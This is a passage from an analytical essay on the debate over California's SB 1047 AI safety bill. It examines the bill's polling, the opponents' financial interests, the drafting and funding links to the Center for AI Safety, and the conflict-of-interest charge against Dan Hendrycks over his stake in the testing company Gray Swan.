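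Anthropic, the large AI company closest to effective altruists, got the bill weakened and then stopped short of endorsing it. If effective altruists had been running a disciplined campaign, one would expect Anthropic to have been the bill's most vocal supporter. A researcher at a leading company told Lovely that colleagues who worked on safety were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter" in July. Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters for the size of the opposition, writing that they had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

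### What Californians told pollsters

Alexander calls the average Californian the bill's most important supporter. Several polls appear to support this, though their results depended heavily on who wrote the question.

The CAIS Action Fund paid for the first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Its question described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release and add reasonable safeguards if the tests showed a system could help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The description included no argument against the proposal, and 77 percent of respondents supported it.

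The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, presented both sides' arguments. Respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents considered this fear-mongering and expected red tape to drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers. Of the respondents, 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. But when AIPI asked whether their own representatives should vote for it, 38 percent weren't sure.

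In August the Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicised a poll with a very different result, in which 46 percent opposed SB 1047 and 28 percent supported it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full questionnaire. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and would make "small startup companies" risk fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The question included no argument for the bill.

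Wiener told The American Prospect that the Chamber's question was the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen, about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that it had taken the question from the bill's language on penalties. The penalties were real, but only developers of covered models faced them, and few people would call a company that can afford to train such a model a small startup. The poll was a real survey with a loaded question, not a push poll in the strict sense, which is a campaign message disguised as a survey.

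AIPI was not neutral either. In August, AIPI's *Poll* used a 65 to 25 percent result to argue against the changes Anthropic wanted. After complaints about its earlier surveys, the institute wrote a new one with Dean Ball. The main question in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* included the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. In that poll, 62 percent of voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 53 percent were in favour.

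| Dates (2024) | Who was behind the poll | Sample | Arguments in the main question | Support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | CAIS Action Fund | 800 likely California voters | None against | 77% / not stated |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% / 20% |
| August 9–12 | Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | Only against | 28% / 46% |
| September 13–14 | AIPI and Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% / 25% |

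Another of the bill's sponsors commissioned a national YouGov survey. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports the result and the sample of 1,136 voters, but not the question voters were asked, so it adds little.

SB 1047 went from trailing by 18 points in the Chamber's poll to leading by 37 in the joint poll five weeks later. Californians probably hadn't changed their minds, since most seem to have had no settled opinion of the bill and to have reacted to each poll's description of it. Still, the joint poll's wording, which Ball helped write, is the fairest test available, and a clear majority supported the bill. That result is hard to reconcile with Ball's claim in August that almost everyone outside the movement opposed it.

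When the same poll named prominent people and groups on each side, the lead narrowed to 48 percent versus 33 percent. The supporters named in AIPI's summary were the legislature's majority, the *Los Angeles Times*, Hinton, Bengio, Musk and a large labour union. CAIS and its donors were not among them, so the result doesn't show whether voters would have cared about effective altruism.

### Whose interests were at stake

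Supporters also said that anyone concerned about self-interest should look first at the bill's opponents. Lovely made this case at the greatest length, writing in *The Nation* that "AI's capitalists are defending their perceived material interests". Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as speaking for small companies, but both had invested in OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent company. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, attacked the bill in a *Fortune* article that did not mention Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her startup. Lovely found that Pelosi's household held shares and options worth at least $16 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

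CAIS had received grants, but they would not grow in value if the bill passed, and Hendrycks had said he would give up his stake in Gray Swan.

In Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), a Lawfare podcast, Wiener too pointed to Google and Meta's opposition in response to the suspicion that the bill favoured the largest developers. He thought the industry simply did not want regulation and had kept Congress from passing a data privacy law for the same reason. Hendrycks had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

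This argument has the same weakness as the one it answers. A stake in OpenAI may explain why an investor dislikes a bill, but the investor may still be right about what the bill would do. *Lies and deception*, which Lovely co-wrote, accuses Andreessen Horowitz of putting profit before truth but credits Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee with good-faith criticism. Alexander identifies Lovely in a footnote as an effective altruist, but the author notes under Lovely's articles in *The Nation* and *The American Prospect* do not mention this. By the standard Lovely applied to Li, some readers would have wanted to know about the affiliation, even though it is not an investment.

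The investors answered that people with money in startups also know how startups work. The venture capitalists' trade association, NVCA (2024), told Newsom that its members supply young companies with "talent and expertise" as well as capital. Wiener agreed up to a point. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) called the two firms' technical knowledge "a welcome and necessary input", but said that neither had yet sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) replied that it was confident he meant to protect Californians, but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Investors probably do know better than a senator how founders will react to legal risk. Anthropic also had a stake, but its knowledge was easier to use because it proposed specific amendments.

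Alexander suggested using share prices to estimate how much the bill would have hurt the industry. On the eve of the veto, prediction markets gave it about a one-in-three chance of becoming law. If the bill would have cut a company's value by 3 percent, the company's shares should have risen by about 1 percent when Newsom vetoed it. Shares in Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. A small effect could be undetectable in one day's trading, and most startups have no listed shares. Alexander took the result as evidence that the bill would not have devastated the industry. The result also weakens Lovely's argument, because if the bill would have cost Alphabet almost nothing, fear for its profits does not explain well why Google fought it.

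## How much of the bill came from its sponsors, and who paid

Brandon Gorrell wrote in Pirate Wires in July 2024 that CAIS wrote SB 1047 "in all but name", in an article about Hendrycks's business interests. Dean Ball used the same phrase in an August essay and referred readers to Gorrell's article. Gorrell relied on a podcast interview about the founding of CAIS's lobbying arm and on a long thread in which Hendrycks explained and defended the bill soon after its introduction. The thread shows that Hendrycks knew the text well, but he would also have known it well if he had only advised on it and promoted it.

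### The bill of intent

Wiener announced an outline, SB 294, in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047. It was an "intent bill", which states what the legislature wants a law to do and invites comments before the full legal text exists. According to Government Technology, SB 294 got as far as the Senate Rules Committee before its withdrawal.

Much of SB 1047 already appears in the press release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The rules would apply to models above some level of computing power. Developers would have to tell the state how they tested for dangers and what they would do if they found one, and they would be liable if they failed to take precautions. Cloud companies would have to check who their largest customers were, and the state would build CalCompute.

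Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener then looked for organisations to help turn the outline into detailed legislation, and that the three sponsors put "technical meat on the bones". If so, Wiener had settled on the general plan before CAIS had any formal role, though CAIS may have spoken to his office earlier. Pirate Wires said in a correction to Gorrell's article that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS then set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill. The correction didn't give a date for the first contact.

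People close to effective altruism did help shape the outline, though through a different group. Wiener's office said it had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy gave the center $1.25 million over two years. The press release quoted Christiano in support. It also said that AI companies would have to practise "responsible scaling", a term Christiano's colleagues were then promoting for policies that require stricter precautions for more capable models.

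Neither Ball nor Gorrell mentioned that a group funded by Open Philanthropy advised on the framework before SB 1047 existed, though this is better evidence for their view than anything they cited about authorship. How much the group contributed is less clear, since "consulted" could mean one phone call or several pages of suggested text. Wiener said he had also consulted "a broad array of experts in industry and academia", and the head of Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund, welcomed the outline too.

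### Who held the pen

Calvin gave his fullest account of the drafting in May 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. He said the sponsors provided technical advice, while Wiener and his legislative director were closely involved and made "the final call" on what went in. Calvin had an interest in saying so, because a bill looks better if an elected senator is in charge of it. Ball was a guest on the same episode, but in his August essay he quoted Calvin on why CAIS had set up a lobbying arm and left out the remark about the final call.

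The claim that Hendrycks's organisation produced the first draft also appeared in Ars Technica that July, in a quotation from Daniel Jeffries, the startup founder who had called Hendrycks dangerous. He said that nonprofits "like Dan Hendrycks' Center for AI Safety" had originally drafted the bill, but the article quoted no evidence from him for this. Some supporters were equally cursory in crediting Wiener. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently finished working at OpenAI, described the bill as written by Wiener and then revised with "pretty much every faction of the AI community" (Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*).

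Both descriptions are less informative than they sound because of how bills are usually written in Sacramento. A sponsor usually brings a legislator an idea and often proposed wording. The legislator's office sends the request to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers put it into statutory form. From then on, the legislator decides which amendments to accept, although a committee can require changes before approving the bill. Exchanges with the counsel's office are confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell who wrote which sentence.

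If CAIS did supply the first full draft, it did what trade associations and unions do for many other bills. People who dislike that practice can still object to it here, and it's reasonable to want to know when an outside group has supplied the wording of a law. SB 1047 was a little unusual in that Wiener published a plan before looking for sponsors. CAIS may well have written many of the sentences in the February text, but "in all but name" implies that Wiener only lent his name. The 2023 outline, his rejection of licensing and strict liability, and his later concessions all count against that.

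### Where the provisions came from

The most disputed number in the bill, 10²⁶ operations, came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models above that size to report to the federal government. Calvin said the bill also took its main categories of danger from the order. But Wiener's outline had already proposed a trigger based on computing power a month before the order.

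Ball would not accept the order as an independent source, because he thought its threshold reflected the movement's influence. He could be right about where the federal government got the threshold. But by February 2024 it was national policy, and the European Union had chosen one ten times lower. A state senator didn't need CAIS to suggest the figure, and CAIS had proposed strict rules for far smaller models.

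The safety and security protocol was modeled on promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 to test their systems for serious dangers before release and protect them against theft. In February 2024, Wiener's office cited these promises in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Calvin described the bill as a way of turning them into law. He also mentioned the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, three months after the bill's introduction. Those can't have been a source for the original text, but they show that the companies were still promising much the same things while some of them lobbied against the bill. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers "already claim to implement" procedures like those in the bill.

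CalCompute is harder to trace. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, credits Economic Security Project Action with the idea. But CalCompute was already in the 2023 outline, and Wiener's office said then that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Either the group had been talking to Wiener before it became a sponsor, or Alexander's anonymous sources gave it too much credit. The rule on cloud prices is more clearly the group's work. It was missing from the 2023 announcement, appeared in February, and matched the group's complaint about the power of cloud companies.

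The rest of the bill was in neither Biden's order nor the companies' promises, and it was most visible in the early text. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. The developer had to leave a margin for safety, allow for what outside experts might later do to the model, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. If it could not exclude the danger, it had to be able to shut the model down. It could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained.

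This put the burden of proof on the developer before the model existed. That makes sense to someone who thinks a model could become dangerous during training and that people might get no second chance after a mistake. CAIS held that view, as did Christiano's group and many effective altruists. The critics are right that the bill's early form reflected a theory of catastrophe that the movement had done more than anyone to develop.

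The theory had also spread well beyond CAIS. In June, the Assembly committee's staff, who did not work for any sponsor, praised the bill as a strong response to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They took that phrase from an open letter by AI company employees. When Wiener introduced another bill on frontier models in 2025, CAIS was not a sponsor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, as sponsors.

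### The amendments

The bill changed a good deal before it reached Newsom, and most of the people who changed it were not its sponsors. The March version could cover a model that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations if it was likely to perform as well as one that reached that number, and the definition did not mention cost. By June, the bill included a $100 million cost minimum. Calvin said Wiener added it partly because of complaints that the bill would hurt startups.

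The Assembly privacy committee made its own changes in June, several of which made the bill stricter. It removed an exemption for developers who could show in advance that a model was safe. It let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the computing thresholds starting in 2027. It also required audits by outside firms, which is relevant to the allegation against Hendrycks.

In August the pressure to change the bill came from industry. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the main changes and the reasons for each, but seldom names who asked for them.

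| Change in August 2024 | Who asked, or the reason given |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division removed, with its main duties moved to an existing agency | Anthropic, which doubted that California could run a new regulator well. Calvin also cited the state's budget deficit |
| Civil penalties limited to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic wanted less enforcement before any harm. Calvin cited worries about "premature enforcement" |
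| Penalty of perjury dropped | No named request. Critics had said the bill would send startup founders to prison |
| "Reasonable assurance" changed to "reasonable care" | No named request. Calvin's reason was that developers cannot foresee every harm |
| Rule on uniform prices removed | Startups and larger companies |
| $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models | A further protection for open-source developers |

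The New York Times, in *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, described the changes as an effort to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google, and reported that some of the suggestions came from Anthropic. Wiener said he had dealt with the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

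Removing the Frontier Model Division mattered most to the effective-altruism argument, because Ball worried most about who would enforce the rules if a new agency had many posts to fill. An existing agency now had that work, but some of the worry remained because the Board of Frontier Models would still oversee the agency. The board also grew from five members to nine, with more expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

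Dropping the perjury provision changed less than the argument over it suggested. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model would not have sent anyone to prison, and existing law on false documents still applied. Brookings counted perjury among the four most important points on which opponents had misrepresented the bill. Another was how confident a developer had to be that its model was safe. Some critics read "reasonable assurance" as close to a guarantee. "Reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, means doing what a sensible developer would have done in the same position. Brookings also found faults in earlier versions of the bill. Under the May text, for example, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it.

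A few of the August changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols, and auditors would have to follow binding rules instead of guidance. The exception for public information became narrower, so that it would not cover a model that assembled a biological weapon from obscure virology papers that only an expert could combine. Calvin gave that example, which is the kind of case people at CAIS worried about. Overall, though, the August text moved away from what the sponsors might have wanted, and Economic Security Project Action lost its pricing rule.

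### Open Philanthropy's grants

The critics' figure of nearly $10 million was about right when Wiener turned to CAIS but too low by the end of 2023. The grant database, which includes Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022), lists four grants. *Center for AI Safety* (2023), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, gives the dates of the last three.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
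|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and research prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" for about a year of operations |
| **Total** | **$12,485,288** | |

All four grants came before SB 1047, and none was for work on it. The February grant is the least relevant, since it paid for philosophers and competition prizes. The other three, totalling about $11.1 million, were for general support, which an organisation can spend on any of its work. They could have paid for laboratory research, rent, or the time of someone who also advised a state senator. Open Philanthropy therefore did not spend $12 million on the bill, but its money had some connection to it.

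Funders usually make an exit grant when they are ending their support, so Open Philanthropy (2023) was apparently preparing to stop funding CAIS four months before Wiener introduced the bill. That does not fit well with the idea that it was directing a campaign. But a year of operating money from October 2023 would have lasted until about the time of the veto, so Open Philanthropy was helping to keep CAIS running the whole time the bill was under consideration. It also knew that CAIS did more than research, since its description of the 2022 grant mentions technical research and "field-building", and its description of the April 2023 grant adds advocacy.

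The grants went to CAIS, the research charity, but the bill's co-sponsor was the separate Action Fund. CAIS wanted another body for lobbying because American charities can do only a limited amount of it. Groups like the Action Fund generally do not have to name their donors publicly, so the best-documented money is what went to CAIS, which did not formally sponsor the bill. The two organisations' shared leadership makes a link between that money and the Action Fund plausible, but the grants alone do not establish one.

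Ball and Gorrell gave no figures for effective-altruist grants to Encode Justice or Economic Security Project Action, so their argument about money concerned only one of the bill's three sponsors. If either of the other two had taken such a grant, readers would also need to know when it came and whether it was for this bill, for AI policy in general, or for something else.

### Spending on lobbying

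California's lobbying disclosures do not show which side spent more on SB 1047. An organisation that employs lobbyists must report each quarter how much it paid them and which bills they tried to influence, but not how much it spent on each bill. Google, the trade group TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 but also lobby on many other subjects, so their totals would greatly overstate what they spent against it. The Action Fund had a much narrower agenda, so its total would be closer to the cost of its work on the bill. Comparing the totals would therefore tend to overstate the opponents' spending on the bill relative to the Action Fund's.

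The opponents plainly had far more money available, but that doesn't show how much they spent. Alexander names the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as influential opponents. The only political payment he gives a figure for is the $200,000 Conway gave in 2021 to the campaign against removing Newsom from office. That gift may have made the governor more willing to hear from Conway, but neither it nor Open Philanthropy's philosophy fellowship was spending on SB 1047. Anyone who counts general support for CAIS as money behind the bill should be equally suspicious of Conway's gift.

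### The housing connection

Ball also claimed that Open Philanthropy's grants to the YIMBY movement had opened "lines of communication" between Wiener and effective altruists years before the AI bill. He relied on Wikipedia for the statement that Open Philanthropy was the movement's first institutional funder. Even if his figures for the grants are right, the money went to housing groups, not to Wiener. Wiener was also committed to the cause early, writing a major housing law, SB 35, in 2017, his first year in the state Senate.

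To show that the housing grants led to the AI bill, Ball would need to identify a person or meeting that connected them, such as a housing advocate who introduced Wiener to Hendrycks, but he doesn't. Open Philanthropy also makes its AI grants through its global catastrophic risks division and handles economic growth in another, though colleagues in different divisions talk to each other.

Wiener's contact with people in San Francisco's AI circles is better documented than the housing grant as a source of his interest in AI risk. Alexander quotes a New York Times report that Wiener attended a series of "A.I. salons" in the city in 2023, where young researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology's future. Calvin likewise said that Wiener became interested by talking to people in the city who were thinking about the risks. Effective altruists were common in those circles, so Ball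 was probably right that Wiener heard their ideas early and often, but he could have heard them socially without the grant.

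## Did Dan Hendrycks have a conflict of interest?

Opponents accused Dan Hendrycks of having a financial interest in SB 1047. While he directed CAIS, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, he owned part of Gray Swan, a company that sold tools for testing AI systems. He could profit if the bill led developers to buy such tools. That would make him the "bootlegger" Martin Casado had trouble finding, a supporter whose business the new rules might help.

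### Three weeks in July

Hendrycks testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2, 2024. Gray Swan was still in "stealth mode", so legislators could not easily have known about it unless he told them. On July 16 the company announced its public launch with two products, Shade and Cygnet. People on X soon suggested that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, and he replied the next day.

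Hendrycks said auditors under SB 1047 would mostly ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" and not "was your testing good enough?" He compared the audits to the work of the accounting firm PwC. He also said that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the audits the bill required, and that as an adviser he was not involved in any such effort.

Brandon Gorrell quoted these replies in his Pirate Wires article of July 19 and called them "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". (One copy, Gorrell (2024), *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, is dated June 19, almost four weeks before the launch it describes.) The headline presented the conflict as a fact, but the summary in Pirate Wires (2024) claimed only that one of the bill's co-sponsors "could have a significant conflict of interest".

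Gorrell rightly noted that "advisor" was an incomplete description, since Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". He also complained that Hendrycks had denied there was a plan to sell audits but hadn't ruled out the possibility. An advisor can't promise much more than that about a company's future.

In a statement on July 25, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047 and that it was not, and would not become, "an AI compliance auditing company". It added that "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", Hendrycks had decided to give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

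Pirate Wires corrected the article twice. One correction was about whether Wiener or CAIS had approached the other first. The other withdrew a claim that the bill would let the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, designate the outside auditors. Gorrell may have been using an old text, because the June version required the division to accredit auditors and the July 3 version removed that requirement. The error made the charge look stronger, since a company whose co-founder had helped with the bill might hope for the new agency's approval.

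### Where the audit requirement came from

Gorrell argued that the bill required outside audits, that the auditors would need test data, that Gray Swan sold a tool that could produce the data, and that Gray Swan's co-founder had helped to shape the bill. The audit requirement changed several times that summer.

| Version of the bill (2024) | Outside audits |
|---|---|
| Before the June 18 hearing | The state would set up an "optional" accreditation process for auditors |
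| After the June 18 hearing | From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model |
| July 3 | From 2028, a developer would hire an independent auditor every year, with no state accreditation |
| Final text | The yearly audits would begin in 2026 |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the audits mandatory. Its staff explained the change in their June analysis but did not name anyone outside the committee who had asked for it. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the start of the hearing. The sponsors' two main witnesses came from Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. A lobbyist for the CAIS Action Fund gave only her name and her client's.

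CAIS could have suggested the audits to the staff in private. But the same committee later made a similar change to SB 53, another Wiener bill, which CAIS did not sponsor. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee added mandatory outside audits before approving it 9 to 0. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee both times, so it seems likely that she and her staff simply wanted audits.

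Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan when he testified for SB 1047, two weeks after the audits became mandatory. He could have had a stake in the audit provision even if he didn't write it.

### What an auditor would have had to judge

Hendrycks's comparison with PwC fits much of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version current when the article came out. An accounting firm could do a good deal of the auditor's work, which would have been to check whether the developer had complied with its duties, report any failures, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff had enough authority to enforce the rules. The developer's safety protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed it.

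But the audit covered all the developer's safety duties, and some of them required technical judgement. The protocol had to identify tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Suppose a developer promised to ask its model 100 questions about dangerous viruses. An accountant could confirm that it had asked all 100, but someone would still have to decide whether 100 were enough to show that the model couldn't help a terrorist. The bill appears to have left at least part of that decision to the auditor. Hendrycks was right about the main purpose of the audits, but he distinguished them too sharply from work that requires technical judgement.

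Gorrell answered that even a firm like PwC would need data that a tool such as Shade had first collected, so Gray Swan could profit without doing any audits itself. This is a better argument than the one about audits, and it would work even if the bill had not required them, because SB 1047 had always required developers to test for catastrophic dangers. CAIS had advised on the bill while Wiener's office was drafting it.

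Shade was a plausible way to meet part of that requirement. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), a company announcement, describes it as software that automatically attacks AI models to find their weaknesses before release. Cygnet, a language model that Gray Swan had trained to resist such attacks, was less relevant because a company spending $100 million on its own model would have had little need for another.

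In its July statement, Gray Swan denied that it would sell audits. It was vaguer about selling testing tools, saying that its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill" and that it wanted to serve developers of every size.

Gorrell also needed to show that the bill would have increased demand for Shade. The bill did not require developers to buy an outside tool, and the largest companies had their own testing teams and had already promised governments that they would test their models. A legal duty could have helped Gray Swan by making these companies test more thoroughly or want outside results that a court would find more convincing than their own, but neither effect was certain.

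Other people involved with the bill worked in testing too. Wiener brought Chris Painter, policy director of METR, to the June hearing to answer technical questions. METR is a nonprofit research group that had worked on safety testing with OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill might have brought it more work, but it has no shareholders who would profit. The charge against Hendrycks was more serious because he owned part of a business.

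### How large the market could have been

In July 2024, probably no developer had a covered model. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that models of that size did not exist yet "but will soon", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

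There would have been, at a reasonable guess, between five and ten likely customers in the bill's first years. Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action in June, spoke of "a handful of companies" spending billions of dollars at the frontier. These included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, and the estimate allows for a few other rich companies.

The one price Pirate Wires reported was about £129,000, for a Gray Swan contract to measure safeguards and hacking ability for the British government. Ten such contracts would have brought in about £1.3 million. A large AI company might have paid much more. If ten companies had each spent $1 million a year with Gray Swan, it would have received $10 million a year, and each company would have paid only 1 percent of the minimum training cost of one covered model.

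These are guesses, and Gray Swan would have had to compete for the work. But $10 million a year, though trivial for the AI industry, would have mattered a great deal to a new company. So Hendrycks could have had a real financial interest in the bill even if it covered only a few developers.

Gorrell also argued that Gray Swan could gain "enormous power" over the industry if its tests became the accepted way to show that a model was safe. The July text gave the company no such role. Developers were to consider guidance from the Frontier Model Division, the federal standards agency NIST and other reputable standard-setting bodies. Gray Swan's tests could still have become common practice, as private companies' tests often do in technical fields, but the company would first have had to persuade others to use them.

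### Actual conflict, apparent conflict and disclosure

A person has a conflict of interest if a private stake could reasonably affect how they do their job, even if they do nothing wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company being sued in their court, for example, has a conflict even if the ruling is fair.

By that standard, Hendrycks probably had an actual but modest conflict. He owned part of a company that sold testing tools, and he was promoting a law that would require its likely customers to test. The best counterargument is that the benefit was too remote, since the bill did not require anyone to buy from Gray Swan and the audits were more than three years away when he testified. Someone who thinks a conflict must involve a large and likely gain could reasonably conclude that he didn't have one.

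The appearance of a conflict is much harder to dispute. Most people would want to know more before relying on the advice of the bill's best-known technical advocate if they learned that he also owned part of a testing company. Gray Swan acknowledged the problem of appearances in its statement.

Disclosure is the weakest part of Hendrycks's defence. Gray Swan was not publicly known until two weeks after he testified, and neither Pirate Wires nor the company reported that he had told legislators about his shares beforehand. If he had privately told Wiener's office or the committee, much of the complaint would disappear. He was an advocate, not a public official, and California sponsors often stand to gain from their own bills. But a legislator would naturally assume that the head of a research charity had no financial interest in the bill, whereas the Chamber of Commerce's interest in lower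 costs for its members is obvious when it testifies.

There is no good evidence that Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan changed the bill. The $100 million cost minimum excluded almost every AI company in California, which was a bad result if he wanted as many customers as possible for Gray Swan. His belief that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe also explains his support for testing better than a share in a startup does.

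### What the divestment settled

Once he gave up his shares, Hendrycks no longer had a direct financial interest in the bill's success. He announced the decision before the August amendments, the final votes and Newsom's veto. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division but kept the outside audits, according to Tech Policy Press's bill tracker. The final text also moved the audits forward by two years, which would have helped a testing company, but by then he had promised to give up any share in the profits. The venture capitalists who opposed the bill kept their investments in AI companies.

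Divesting could not change the fact that Hendrycks had promoted the bill for months while, according to Gorrell, Gray Swan was developing its products. The company announced that he had decided to divest, but did not say when he would transfer his shares or whether he would sell them, return them or give them away. He also remained an adviser. An unpaid adviser can still want a company to do well, out of friendship or for the sake of his own reputation, though that is a much weaker interest than ownership.

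Scott Alexander overstated Hendrycks's sacrifice in Astral Codex Ten, writing admiringly that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" accused him of a conflict. Alexander then explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan shares had been worth far less, and that the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks said he had turned down. The $20 million figure therefore comes from Hendrycks, through a writer who supported the bill.

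### xAI and effective altruism

Hendrycks had been xAI's safety adviser since 2023. TIME reported that he held no equity and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a conference biography, gives the same terms and shows that he still had the role in April 2025. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his joke that the new job paid "$12 a year instead of $1".

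This record makes it less likely that he supported SB 1047 for the money. It also makes the Gray Swan shares harder to excuse as an oversight, because he had recognised the same problem at xAI a year earlier and avoided it.

Hendrycks also advised xAI, which was likely to become a covered developer, so the bill would have imposed costs on both xAI and its competitors. He had no shares in the company and received a token salary, so he had little to gain or lose financially. But he had access to Musk, which was useful to the bill's supporters in August.

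Hendrycks's connection to effective altruism is less clear than his critics suggested. According to press reports, the movement had influenced him since his first year at university, and he took part in a programme run by 80,000 Hours. He has told journalists that he is not an effective altruist, but that does not change the documented funding of CAIS, which he directs.

The conflict-of-interest charge doesn't depend on whether Hendrycks was an effective altruist. A co-founder of Gray Swan who had never heard of effective altruism would have had the same financial reason to want more testing. The charge is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the effective-altruism argument, which held that the bill's supporters were dangerous because they sincerely believed AI might kill everyone. Hendrycks could have had both motives, but evidence that he stood to profit doesn't show that he was acting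 on that belief, or vice versa.

### What Gray Swan has sold since

Gray Swan grew without SB 1047. In May 2026 it announced that it had raised $40 million from investors and had more than 20 customers, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the users of its platform. It sold Shade alongside Cygnal, which monitors AI systems while people use them and blocks dangerous behaviour. It also ran Arena, an ongoing competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. Link's announcement calls Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter co-founders and does not mention Hendrycks.

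Gorrell was right about who might buy Gray Swan's tools, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the developers that SB 1047 was meant to cover. He also had a point about influence, because eleven recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, cite the company's evaluations. But all this happened after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which supports the company's 2024 claim that its business did not depend on the bill.

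Gray Swan still cites regulation in its sales pitch. In the 2026 announcement, it tells potential customers that "global regulatory frameworks" are tightening and that the cost of using unsecured AI is rising.

The company did not publish its valuation, so the value of Hendrycks's former stake is unknown. If the new investors received a fifth of the company for their $40 million, a fairly typical share, the company was worth $200 million and each 1 percent was worth $2 million. On that assumption, even a founder's small stake would have become valuable without the bill.

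## Which opponents used the argument, and where

Two weeks after Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener a 14-page letter against SB 1047. The letter, signed by the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, did not mention Hendrycks, Gray Swan, CAIS, Open Philanthropy or effective altruism. Most other opponents also left the effective-altruism argument out of their letters, although it was popular on podcasts, in newsletters and on X.

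### The Andreessen Horowitz letter

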